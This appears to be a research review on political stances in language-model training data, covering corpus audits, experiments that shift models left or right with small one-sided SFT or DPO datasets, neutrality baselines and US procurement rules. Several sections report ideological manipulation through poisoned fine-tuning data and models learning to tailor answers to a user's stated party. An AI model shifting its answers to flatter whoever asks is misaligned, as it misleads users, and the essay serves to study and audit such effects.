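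| Model | Correlation with C4 | p-value | Topics with the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.030 | 86.7% (13 of 15) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.40 | 0.137 | 80% (12 of 15) |

The agreement on direction is limited evidence of a link between training data and model stances. According to OwnYourAI, C4 had a supportive stance on 80% of the topics, so a model that supported every topic would also match C4 on 80% of them. The correlations are more informative, but only Llama's is statistically significant, and the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

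The balance on economic issues also conflicts with the results for RefinedWeb, another collection of web text. In its summary, the company describes C4 as supportive of a free market economy, whereas Ceron and colleagues found 1,153 documents in RefinedWeb that opposed free-market policies and only 397 that supported them. The datasets may really differ, but the choice of topics and the method of rating documents probably contribute to the conflict too. Having people rate the same few hundred economic documents from both datasets would help explain it.

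### A comparison that could separate the explanations

To show that a model reflects its own training data, researchers need to find that it matches those data better than it matches someone else's. For Falcon and Pythia, this advantage is

½ [r(Falcon, RefinedWeb) + r(Pythia, Pile)] − ½ [r(Falcon, Pile) + r(Pythia, RefinedWeb)]

The first half is (0.88 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.77. RefinedWeb and the Pile are nearly identical on the eight issues, so the second half must lie between about 0.72 and 0.82. The advantage is therefore between −0.05 and +0.05, and more data about these two models couldn't make it large.

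UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* describes research published in *Nature* in which chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Similar patterns appeared across 37 countries with different degrees of media control. Because the model stays constant while the text it learned from varies by language, a general left lean can't explain the difference. However, a chatbot may also adapt its answers to Chinese speakers' presumed preferences, as it does with self-described Republicans.

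The clearest test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on SFT datasets that have the same prompts but opposing answers on each issue. For example, answers in the first dataset could support more welfare spending and tighter migration rules, while those in the second oppose both. If the model learns stances from its SFT data, the first copy should end up to the left of the second on welfare and to its right on migration. If its stances come mainly from pretraining, or if SFT only makes existing stances easier to measure, both copies should change in much the same way. Testing each copy with users who say they are liberal, say they are conservative or don't state their politics would show whether a difference persists across users.

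For DPO, the two datasets should contain the same pairs of responses, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped on the issues being tested. Any systematic difference between the resulting models must then come from the labels.

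## Experiments that change the training data

Experiments can separate the effect of fine-tuning data from what a model had already learned, which correlations can't. Researchers have altered the data in several ways and tested the resulting models. Most used data far more one-sided than any general-purpose dataset, so the evidence that political data can shift a model's political leaning is clearer than the evidence on how much ordinary data does.

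### Deliberately one-sided data

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, showed early on that DPO can push a model left or right. They collected posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to filter the posts, write an instruction that each remaining post could answer, and then write two opposing responses to each instruction. The chosen response was always the one from the target side. In the right-leaning dataset, for example, the chosen response to a question about President Biden's policies describes devastating consequences, and the rejected one describes positive ones.

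The right-leaning dataset had 2,800 pairs and the left-leaning one had 2,300. As training progressed, GPT-4 rated the models' answers to a few political questions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the researchers also gave the models the Political Compass Test. Training on the right-leaning pairs moved both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the right, and training on the left-leaning pairs moved Llama 3 8B to the left.

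Every pair was a contrast pair and the same side always won, so label asymmetry was at its maximum of 50 points. The test was crude, with only five questions, one of which appears twice in the published list. Still, Llama moved in opposite directions, which a general side effect of fine-tuning can't explain.

SFT can have a similar effect with very little data. For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to each of about 6,000 instructions on six topics. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 examples from one side of one topic. The models usually moved towards that side on other topics too. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science.

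Training on as few as 100 partisan examples shifted a model, as did training on a mixture in which only 2% of the examples were partisan. Right-leaning data caused especially large shifts, probably in part because both models started on the left and had more room to move right. GPT-4 wrote the training responses and judged the results, which could have inflated the effect, but its judgements largely matched those of human annotators and two other models.

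### The same responses with different feedback

Agiza and colleagues' two datasets came from different websites, so they differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and candidate responses the same and changed only who gave the feedback. They simulated users whose choices they based on real Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys. One copy of each model learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse.

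The researchers tested both copies of each model on 160 new questions that divide the parties sharply. Averaged over five runs, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. For any one model, this would happen by chance once in 32 times.

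A 90–10 audience doesn't produce 90–10 labels. Suppose Democrats prefer the left-leaning response 75% of the time and Republicans prefer it 35% of the time. The mostly Democratic audience then chooses it in

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 71%

of pairs, and the mostly Republican audience chooses it in 39%. The label asymmetries are +21 and −11 points, and the first is about the same as in the invented dataset B. The labels in this experiment may therefore have been less extreme than the audiences.

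The strength of training mattered at least as much. With a gentler training set-up, the two copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. An auditor therefore can't predict how a given label asymmetry will affect a model's politics without knowing how the developer will train on the data.

Törnberg and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, in which they gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

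| Feedback from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The decline is nearly linear. In the last row, both copies learned from the same population, so 3.8% is also a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance alone. But each row comes from a single run of a very small model, and all the feedback concerned political questions.

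In another test, the data contained equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, but each prompt identified the user's party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of the test questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3–4%. Each model was trained only once, so this is tentative evidence that labels with no overall asymmetry can teach a model to agree with whoever is asking.

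### Feedback from liberal and conservative raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts were related to gender, and liberals and conservatives rated responses from the same pool, so a difference in topic can't explain a difference between the groups.

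Raters with similar politics often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, far below what researchers would accept from trained coders. But these raters were expressing their own reactions, so low agreement doesn't mean they made mistakes.

The researchers took equal numbers of ratings from each group and used DPO to train separate versions of seven models. On average, the versions trained on liberal feedback scored about 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness, which the researchers define as identifying and considering the user's emotions.

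A response can show emotional awareness whether it supports or opposes abortion rights. Ali and colleagues didn't test the models' positions on any policy, so their result doesn't show that feedback from liberals makes a model more left-wing.

The direction of the difference is also surprising, because conservatives had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, with odds of giving a higher rating about 27% greater than liberals' odds. However, DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a general habit of giving high ratings should cancel out. Perhaps liberals distinguished more sharply between good and bad responses, or GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models, applied a standard closer to theirs. Having people from both groups rate the trained models' responses would help distinguish these explanations.

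Ali and colleagues also used the toxicity ratings to compare ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging the ratings for each response reduced it by 0.229, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. The reduction from keeping every rating was about 53% larger than the reduction from a majority vote.

Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings of only 1,761 responses. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one rating per response, as a majority vote does. The advantage over majority voting therefore probably comes from preserving strong minority reactions. If one rater strongly agrees that a response is toxic and two are neutral, the average rounds to "agree" but the majority vote is "neutral".

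Training only on responses that all raters agreed on reduced toxicity by just 0.039. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so this method discarded most of the data.

These results don't contradict the earlier calculation in which majority votes increased label asymmetry, because in the toxicity experiment the vote mostly discarded information about how strongly people felt.

### Political changes from non-political data

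A model's political answers can change even if its new training data contain no politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. One copy learned from 98 examples naming teams from coastal states, and the other from 99 examples naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative.

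Both copies changed, but not in that way. On nine political questions with answers from 0 to 9, their answers were similar to each other and often differed from the original model's. For example, the original model's score for supporting the immigration enforcement agency ICE was 5, while both copies often scored 0. Both copies also scored higher than the original on support for the constitutional right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, but their answers supported abortion too.

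Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. The fine-tuning also seems to have damaged the models. When Terry asked the coastal copy to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Some of the new political answers may therefore have been noise, and it's hard to tell how many with one training run per dataset.

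Kamal and colleagues found a similar problem with more ordinary tasks. They fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks. The neutral datasets contained film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the Political Compass Test under many prompts and settings, which produced 2,693 results.

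The test gives a social score and an economic score, so each kind of data has 32 comparisons with the original models. Neutral data changed the score significantly in 26 comparisons, and political data in 24. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data made no difference.

That conclusion is too strong, because a count of significant changes leaves out their size and direction. Llama 3's social score moved 0.8 points in one direction after training on general conversations and 1.5 points in the other after training on political ones, on a scale from −10 to 10. Its economic score moved 3.2 points after training on mathematics but only 0.4 points after training on political questions and answers. The content clearly mattered in some cases, though not in the way its politics would suggest.

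The significance tests also treat many tests of one fine-tuned model as separate evidence. Kamal and colleagues trained three copies of each model on the scientific summaries with different random seeds, but compared the copies on how well they wrote summaries, not on their political scores.

Both studies give auditors a reason not to attribute every change after fine-tuning to the politics of the data. A model that moves left after training on a dataset might also have moved left after training on film reviews. It is better to compare two models that had the same kind of training on data that differed only in the political feature of interest.

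### Training models to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to reduce political asymmetry by training Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts targeted consistent framing. For each topic in this half, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. It then rated each new response from 1 to 5 according to which example the response resembled more, and a rating of 3 earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that the model couldn't earn a high reward with evasive answers. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

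With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model's score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's matched requests, which the training didn't use, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

The method treats the midpoint between Gemini's two examples as balanced. If the right-leaning example is more extreme than the left-leaning one, the midpoint will lean right, and so will the trained model. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked the examples for it, but no human wrote or labeled any of them. Their results suggest that developers can reduce unequal treatment with little data. They don't show what caused the unequal treatment, because a remedy can work whether the problem came from pretraining or preference labels.

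*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested fine-tuning on one-sided responses with descriptions of their perspective. For matched political requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses from four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the requests and responses alone. A second version also got a description of the perspective behind each response, and a third got the same descriptions in random order. At test time, the second and third versions got a new description asking for unbiased treatment.

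| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned without descriptions | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with correct descriptions | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |

The shuffled version makes this a well-designed experiment. Since it did no better than the version without descriptions, the 15-point improvement must have come from correct information about each response's perspective, not from the extra text. But fine-tuning on the one-sided responses had lowered even-handedness by 32 points, and correct descriptions recovered less than half of that. Developers who can leave such responses out should probably do so.

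The low score without descriptions may reflect random variation in quality rather than a model that favoured one side. Claude wrote strong responses when the perspective matched the request and weak ones when it didn't. If half the responses on each side were strong, a model without descriptions might learn to produce strong and weak responses at random. Two such responses would match in quality half the time, which is almost exactly the observed score.

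### Comparison with ordinary datasets

The asymmetry in a published SFT dataset may be large enough to affect a model. Chen and colleagues shifted their models with a mixture in which 2% of the examples were partisan. In the audit by Ceron and colleagues, the excess of left-leaning over right-leaning documents was about 1.9% of Olmo 3's SFT data.

However, it would probably have a smaller effect than Chen and colleagues' examples. Those were responses GPT-4 wrote to express one side's views, whereas some of Olmo's left-leaning documents may only be refusals of offensive requests. Olmo's base model also already leaned left, so left-leaning examples had less room to change it.

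The gap is much wider for preference data. If the earlier rough estimates are right, Dolci's 260,000 preference pairs include about 1,100 contrast pairs. If left-leaning responses won 70% of those, they would have 440 more wins than right-leaning ones, which is less than 0.2% of the data. Agiza and colleagues used five to six times as many pairs (2,300 to 2,800), all favouring one side, and didn't mix in any non-political pairs. The 70% is an assumption, because nobody has published how often left-leaning responses win in Dolci.

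### A missing dose-response experiment

No published experiment appears to vary label asymmetry alone in a real preference mixture. Törnberg and colleagues came closest by gradually replacing feedback, but their data were simulated and entirely political. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) used five datasets of tweets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from the left, but these datasets differed in their text rather than their labels. Movva and colleagues swapped labels in a real preference dataset, but they targeted refusals rather than politics.

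Researchers could run the missing experiment with Dolci. They would find the contrast pairs, then make five versions of the dataset in which the left-leaning response is preferred in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of those pairs. All versions would contain the same prompts and responses, and the labels on the other pairs would not change, so content asymmetry and contrast share would stay constant.

The new labels should be random apart from the target percentage, but this creates a difficulty. Suppose the left won 70% of the contrast pairs originally. Random labels that favour the left 90% of the time would contradict

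0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%

of the original labels, while labels that favour the left 10% of the time would contradict 66%. If the original labels usually picked the better answer, the second model would learn to prefer worse answers as well as right-leaning ones. The researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of pairs that each side originally won. The new labels then contradict half of the original ones in every version. With 1,100 contrast pairs, of which the right won 330, they could use 660 and remove the other 440 from all five versions.

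The DPO formula predicts that the initial push towards left-leaning answers is proportional to the label asymmetry, q − 0.5, where q is the left's win rate. Doubling the asymmetry should therefore double the effect early in training. If training continued until the loss stopped falling, the effect would follow log(q / (1 − q)) and rise more steeply as q neared 0% or 100%.

Each version needs several training runs. Suppose the share of left-leaning answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five runs per version, the margin of error for the effect of a 10-point increase in the left's win rate would be

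10 × 1.96 × 4 / √[5 × (40² + 20² + 0² + 20² + 40²)] ≈ 0.55 points

This experiment takes 25 runs for one base model. The researchers should repeat it with other base models, because reward models can inherit preferences from their base models, and chatbots may too.

Researchers should compare the five versions with each other, using the 50% version as the reference. Comparing them with the model before DPO would mix the effect of the political labels with the side effects that Terry and Kamal and colleagues found. The tests should include forced-choice questions, open-ended questions and matched requests, each with and without a user who mentions being liberal or conservative.

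If the five models turned out the same, it might be because the 660 contrast pairs are only 0.25% of the dataset. The researchers could check by removing non-political pairs at random until the contrast pairs made up 2% of the data, and then 10%. An effect that appeared only at 10% would suggest that label asymmetry in Dolci is too diluted to matter much, even if one side wins nearly every contrast pair.

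## Which baseline counts as balanced

Olmo 3's SFT data contain 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. It is tempting to conclude straight away that the data are biased, but the ratio alone can't support that conclusion. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The dataset has 6.28 left-leaning documents per right-leaning document.
2. A balanced dataset would have B left-leaning documents per right-leaning document.
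3. 6.28 is well above B.
4. Developers should make their datasets balanced in this sense.
5. Therefore the dataset is biased to the left.

Critics usually state the measurement and the conclusion, but tacitly assume that the balanced ratio, B, is 1. Counting documents cannot establish what B should be, or that developers should aim for it. Someone who replies that the measured ratio only reflects what is on the internet has chosen a different B, and has to justify that choice too.

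### Five baselines

The simplest baseline is one left-leaning document for each right-leaning one. Anyone can check whether a dataset meets it without deciding which side is right. To meet it, Olmo's developers would have to remove about 84% of the left-leaning documents or collect six times as many right-leaning ones.

Under a public-opinion baseline, the data should divide as the population does. For Americans as a whole, that means nearly equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text, so B would again be about 1. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25% of people typically score as liberal on the Pew Research Center's ten-item ideology index, 25% as conservative and 40–50% in the middle. The data should therefore also contain nearly twice as much moderate text as left-leaning text. The Olmo 3 audit can't test that, because its neutral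 category combines moderate political writing with text that has no political content.

The public is often far from evenly split on single issues, so a dataset could match public opinion overall but not on any one issue. An auditor also has to choose which public to use, such as American adults, voters, or everyone in the world who uses the chatbot. The public's opinions should come from a survey, but Neuman and colleagues compared seven chatbots with a typical American whose views the chatbots themselves had estimated. They say that using the midpoint of each scale would have given nearly the same result, but that would not hold on an issue where most people are on one side.

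Comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining text isolates what changed after pretraining. Olmo 3's main pretraining collection has a left-to-right ratio of 1.77, so the SFT ratio is about 3.5 times as high, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.2 to 3.9 if the labels are correct. The choice of collection matters, since the SFT ratio is only 2.5 times that of the Pile. Ceron and colleagues report that the left-leaning share of text fell from 3.84% in the pretraining data to 2.27% in the SFT data, while the right-leaning share fell by a factor of six, from 2.17% to 0.36%. This baseline helps find the stage at which a lean grew, but it doesn't show that web text is fair, and a dataset that copied the web's lean exactly would count as balanced.

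If the baseline is agreement with established fact, the auditor checks whether factual claims in the data are true and whether the errors favour one side, regardless of the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Suppose 5% of the documents on each side of the SFT sample contain a false claim. The error rates are equal, but the sample has 164 left-leaning documents with errors and only 26 right-leaning ones, so an auditor should report counts as well as rates. Training on accurate data may also make a model lean to one side, since Fulay and colleagues' reward models scored left-leaning statements higher after training on plain facts.

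Equal treatment of matched requests requires answers to be equally good for both sides, however many requests each side makes. If 628 users ask for a left-leaning speech and 100 ask for a right-leaning one, a ratio of 6.28, the dataset passes as long as all the speeches are equally good, but a dataset with 100 speeches for each side fails if the left's are well argued and the right's are weak.

Preference data need a baseline for labels too, and a 50% win rate isn't automatically the right one:

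| Baseline | Balanced documents | Balanced labels in contrast pairs | Olmo 3's SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | One left per right | Left wins 50% | 6.3 times the baseline |
| US public opinion | About one to one overall, but different on each issue | Left wins as often as the public prefers its answer | About 6 times the baseline overall |
| Pretraining text | 1.77 left per right | Left wins 50%, so DPO keeps the existing balance | 3.5 times the baseline |
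| Established fact | No false claims, at any ratio | The more accurate answer wins | Unknown |
| Equal treatment | Equally good answers to matched requests | Left wins as often as right does in the mirror image | Unknown |

Even if the labels match public opinion exactly, the model may not, because DPO can make its preferences much more lopsided than the labels.

### A factual dispute and a value dispute

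Suppose a dataset has 1,000 one-sided documents on whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming and 1,000 on whether a murderer can deserve to be executed. On each question, 80% of the documents take the position more common on the left. The evidence that human activity is the main cause of warming is overwhelming, although Americans on the left accept this more readily than those on the right. The question about execution is one of values. The dataset figures are invented, as are the figures below for public opinion and pretraining text.

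| Baseline | Left's balanced share, warming | Verdict on warming | Left's balanced share, execution | Verdict on execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 50% | 30 points too far left | 50% | 30 points too far left |
| Public opinion | 65% | 15 points too far left | 45% | 35 points too far left |
| Pretraining text | 75% | 5 points too far left | 60% | 20 points too far left |
| Established fact | 100% | 20 points too far right | None | No verdict |
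| Equal treatment | None | Depends on the answers | None | Depends on the answers |

By the standard of established fact, the 200 documents that deny the human cause of warming are errors, and adding 600 more to reach an even split would make the dataset worse. A document can still explain accurately what sceptics believe and why, as long as it doesn't present those beliefs as true.

No discovery could show that a murderer deserves to die, so established fact can't serve as the baseline for that question. But documents often mix moral and factual questions. An essay against the death penalty may also claim that executions don't deter murder, which researchers can test. An auditor should check that claim against the research and judge the moral argument by another baseline.

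For most purposes, the best baseline probably combines accuracy for factual claims with equal treatment for values. Equal treatment doesn't penalise a dataset for what its users happened to ask, but it can't detect unsolicited political opinions in answers, so the counts are still worth publishing.

### Mirroring, balancing and documenting

The case for mirroring the public is democratic. Nobody elected the annotators who label preference pairs or the companies that hire them, so it isn't obvious why their politics should have more influence than anyone else's. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give related reasons for wanting neutrality, including that people can reasonably disagree and that it is hard to know which view is best. Giving the two main parties equal space has a similar appeal, and it protects the smaller party when opinion is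 lopsided. However, the public can be wrong about facts, and parties change their positions. If one party took a much more extreme position on immigration, the midpoint between the parties would shift towards it, even without new evidence or arguments.

Others object that equal balance would distort the evidence. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", presenting a less credible view alongside a well-supported one as if they were equally valid. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on equal amounts from each may have to include misinformation. This objection is strong for factual questions about global warming but weak for moral questions such as whether murderers deserve to die.

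Neuman and colleagues object to the word "bias", which they found in the title or abstract of 11 of 12 papers on the politics of language models. They reserve it for judgement that is inaccurate, prejudiced or closed-minded. They see a chatbot's ranking of care and fairness above loyalty and authority as a legitimate difference of principle. They are right that a liberal answer isn't necessarily faulty. But a conservative who values loyalty as much as fairness can reasonably ask why one set of principles dominates the training data, even if they have no complaint about accuracy. Neuman and colleagues also rely partly on chatbots' explanations of their own answers, which are weak evidence of what caused the chatbots' political lean. They acknowledge that these explanations have limits.

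Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the political composition of their data rather than balance it equally, so that other people can trace a model's behaviour to its source and decide whether to use the model. They chose the word "stance" over "bias" because readers often assume that bias needs correcting. They also argue that giving every opinion an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights, and their example is defences of Nazism. That is a good reason to exclude some views, but it isn't an argument against giving equal space to two mainstream positions on taxes.

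Documentation is the easiest of these demands to defend, because people who disagree about the baseline can all use the same figures. But a school that reads "6.28 to 1" on a data sheet still needs a baseline to decide whether that ratio is acceptable.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is also a political position, so the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Outsiders also can't reliably verify neutrality, since they can't observe a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer.

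These arguments show that no dataset can be neutral in every sense at once, but a dataset can still meet one stated baseline. Meeting the equal-amounts baseline, for example, takes only simple arithmetic. Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They use the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks.

Four of these concern single answers. Suppose a user asks what percentage of the budget should go to schools. A model can refuse, avoid the question by saying that schools serve children between 5 and 18, present all the reasonable views, or give one view and label it as partial. Refusal treats all viewpoints alike but is useless to the person asking. Presenting all the reasonable views is useful but makes the answer long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Even stating a fact, such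 as that schools currently get 30%, may sound like an endorsement of that share.

Developers who write SFT examples have to choose among these approaches, and a count of left- and right-leaning examples can hide their choice because refusals, evasions and balanced surveys could all be coded as neutral, though they would produce very different chatbots. If the examples refuse only conservative requests, each refusal may look neutral even though the dataset treats the two sides unequally.

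Fisher and colleagues also define neutrality for a whole system. One version, "uniform neutrality", requires

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's output, x is the input, and K and L are two sets of metadata, for example about the user. This differs from the matched-request baseline, which changes the political direction of the request itself. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still fail, by giving self-described Republicans and Democrats different answers to the same question.

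### What the US government asks for

The US government has defined neutrality for the chatbots it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

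Truth-seeking is close to the baseline of established fact. Ideological neutrality matches none of the five baselines, because it depends on intent and disclosure. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the disclosure requirement with documents such as evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation). An accidental ratio of 6.28 would therefore not seem to breach the wording, but deliberately adding partisan essays might, arguably even if the aim was to balance the two sides.

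The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes as including distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts such as systemic racism. Distorting facts is a fault by any standard, but left and right disagree about how much systemic racism explains, so the order seems to favor one side of that question while calling for neutrality.

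*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the government's budget director, gives the details. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a summary document about the model, system or data, and for a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, including the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Such tests are nearer to checking for equal treatment than for equal amounts, and the memo sets no left-right ratio for training data. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. Its requirements don't apply to models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check them. This may exempt the models whose training data outsiders can audit.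 Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, came closer to regulating datasets and then retreated. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the agency's June 2026 draft named training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content. The draft also required contractors to "ensure" compliance, whereas a March draft had asked only for commercial efforts.

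The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 is much softer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause has therefore moved towards accuracy as its main aim, though a formal rulemaking could change it again.

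Other buyers have kept the original wording. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance with both principles is mandatory and gave them contract templates to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore face different definitions of bias.

### More than two sides, and more than one country

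Every left-right ratio assumes that political text has two sides. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies politics and that their method discards centrist text. Their scheme also fits libertarians badly, because it counts support for a liberal society as left and support for free markets as right. An essay in favour of both gay marriage and lower taxes therefore has no clear label.

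When an issue has several positions, an auditor can compare the share of documents p_k that take each position k with its baseline share b_k:

distance = ½ × Σ_k |p_k − b_k|

The distance is the share of documents that would have to change position to match the baseline. Suppose 60% of the documents about cannabis support legal sales, 30% support ending penalties for possession only, and 10% support keeping it a crime. If the baseline is equal shares, each position should have a third of the documents, and the distance is about 27 percentage points.

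Now suppose the auditor divides support for legal sales into support for private shops and support for state-run shops, each with 30% of the documents. The baseline for each of the four positions falls to a quarter, and the distance drops to 15 points, although the documents are the same. The meaning of "equal amounts" therefore depends on which positions the auditor lists, and that choice can favour a side. A baseline based on public opinion is less affected by this, because people who support legal sales would also divide between the two kinds of shop.

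A scale built on American politics also works poorly in other countries. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on articles from the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019 and removed non-English documents from their samples. Support for public health insurance is a left-wing position in the United States, but conservative parties in much of Europe also support it. An American scale could therefore make a French dataset look left-leaning even if French parties had equal space in it. Other disputes, such as India's over reserving university places for disadvantaged castes, hardly fit the scale.

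A multilingual dataset such as Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, needs a separate result for each country, based on issues and positions that local coders choose. Averaging the results into one left-right score could hide a left lean in Brazil and a right lean in Italy, because they would cancel out even though users in both countries got one-sided answers.
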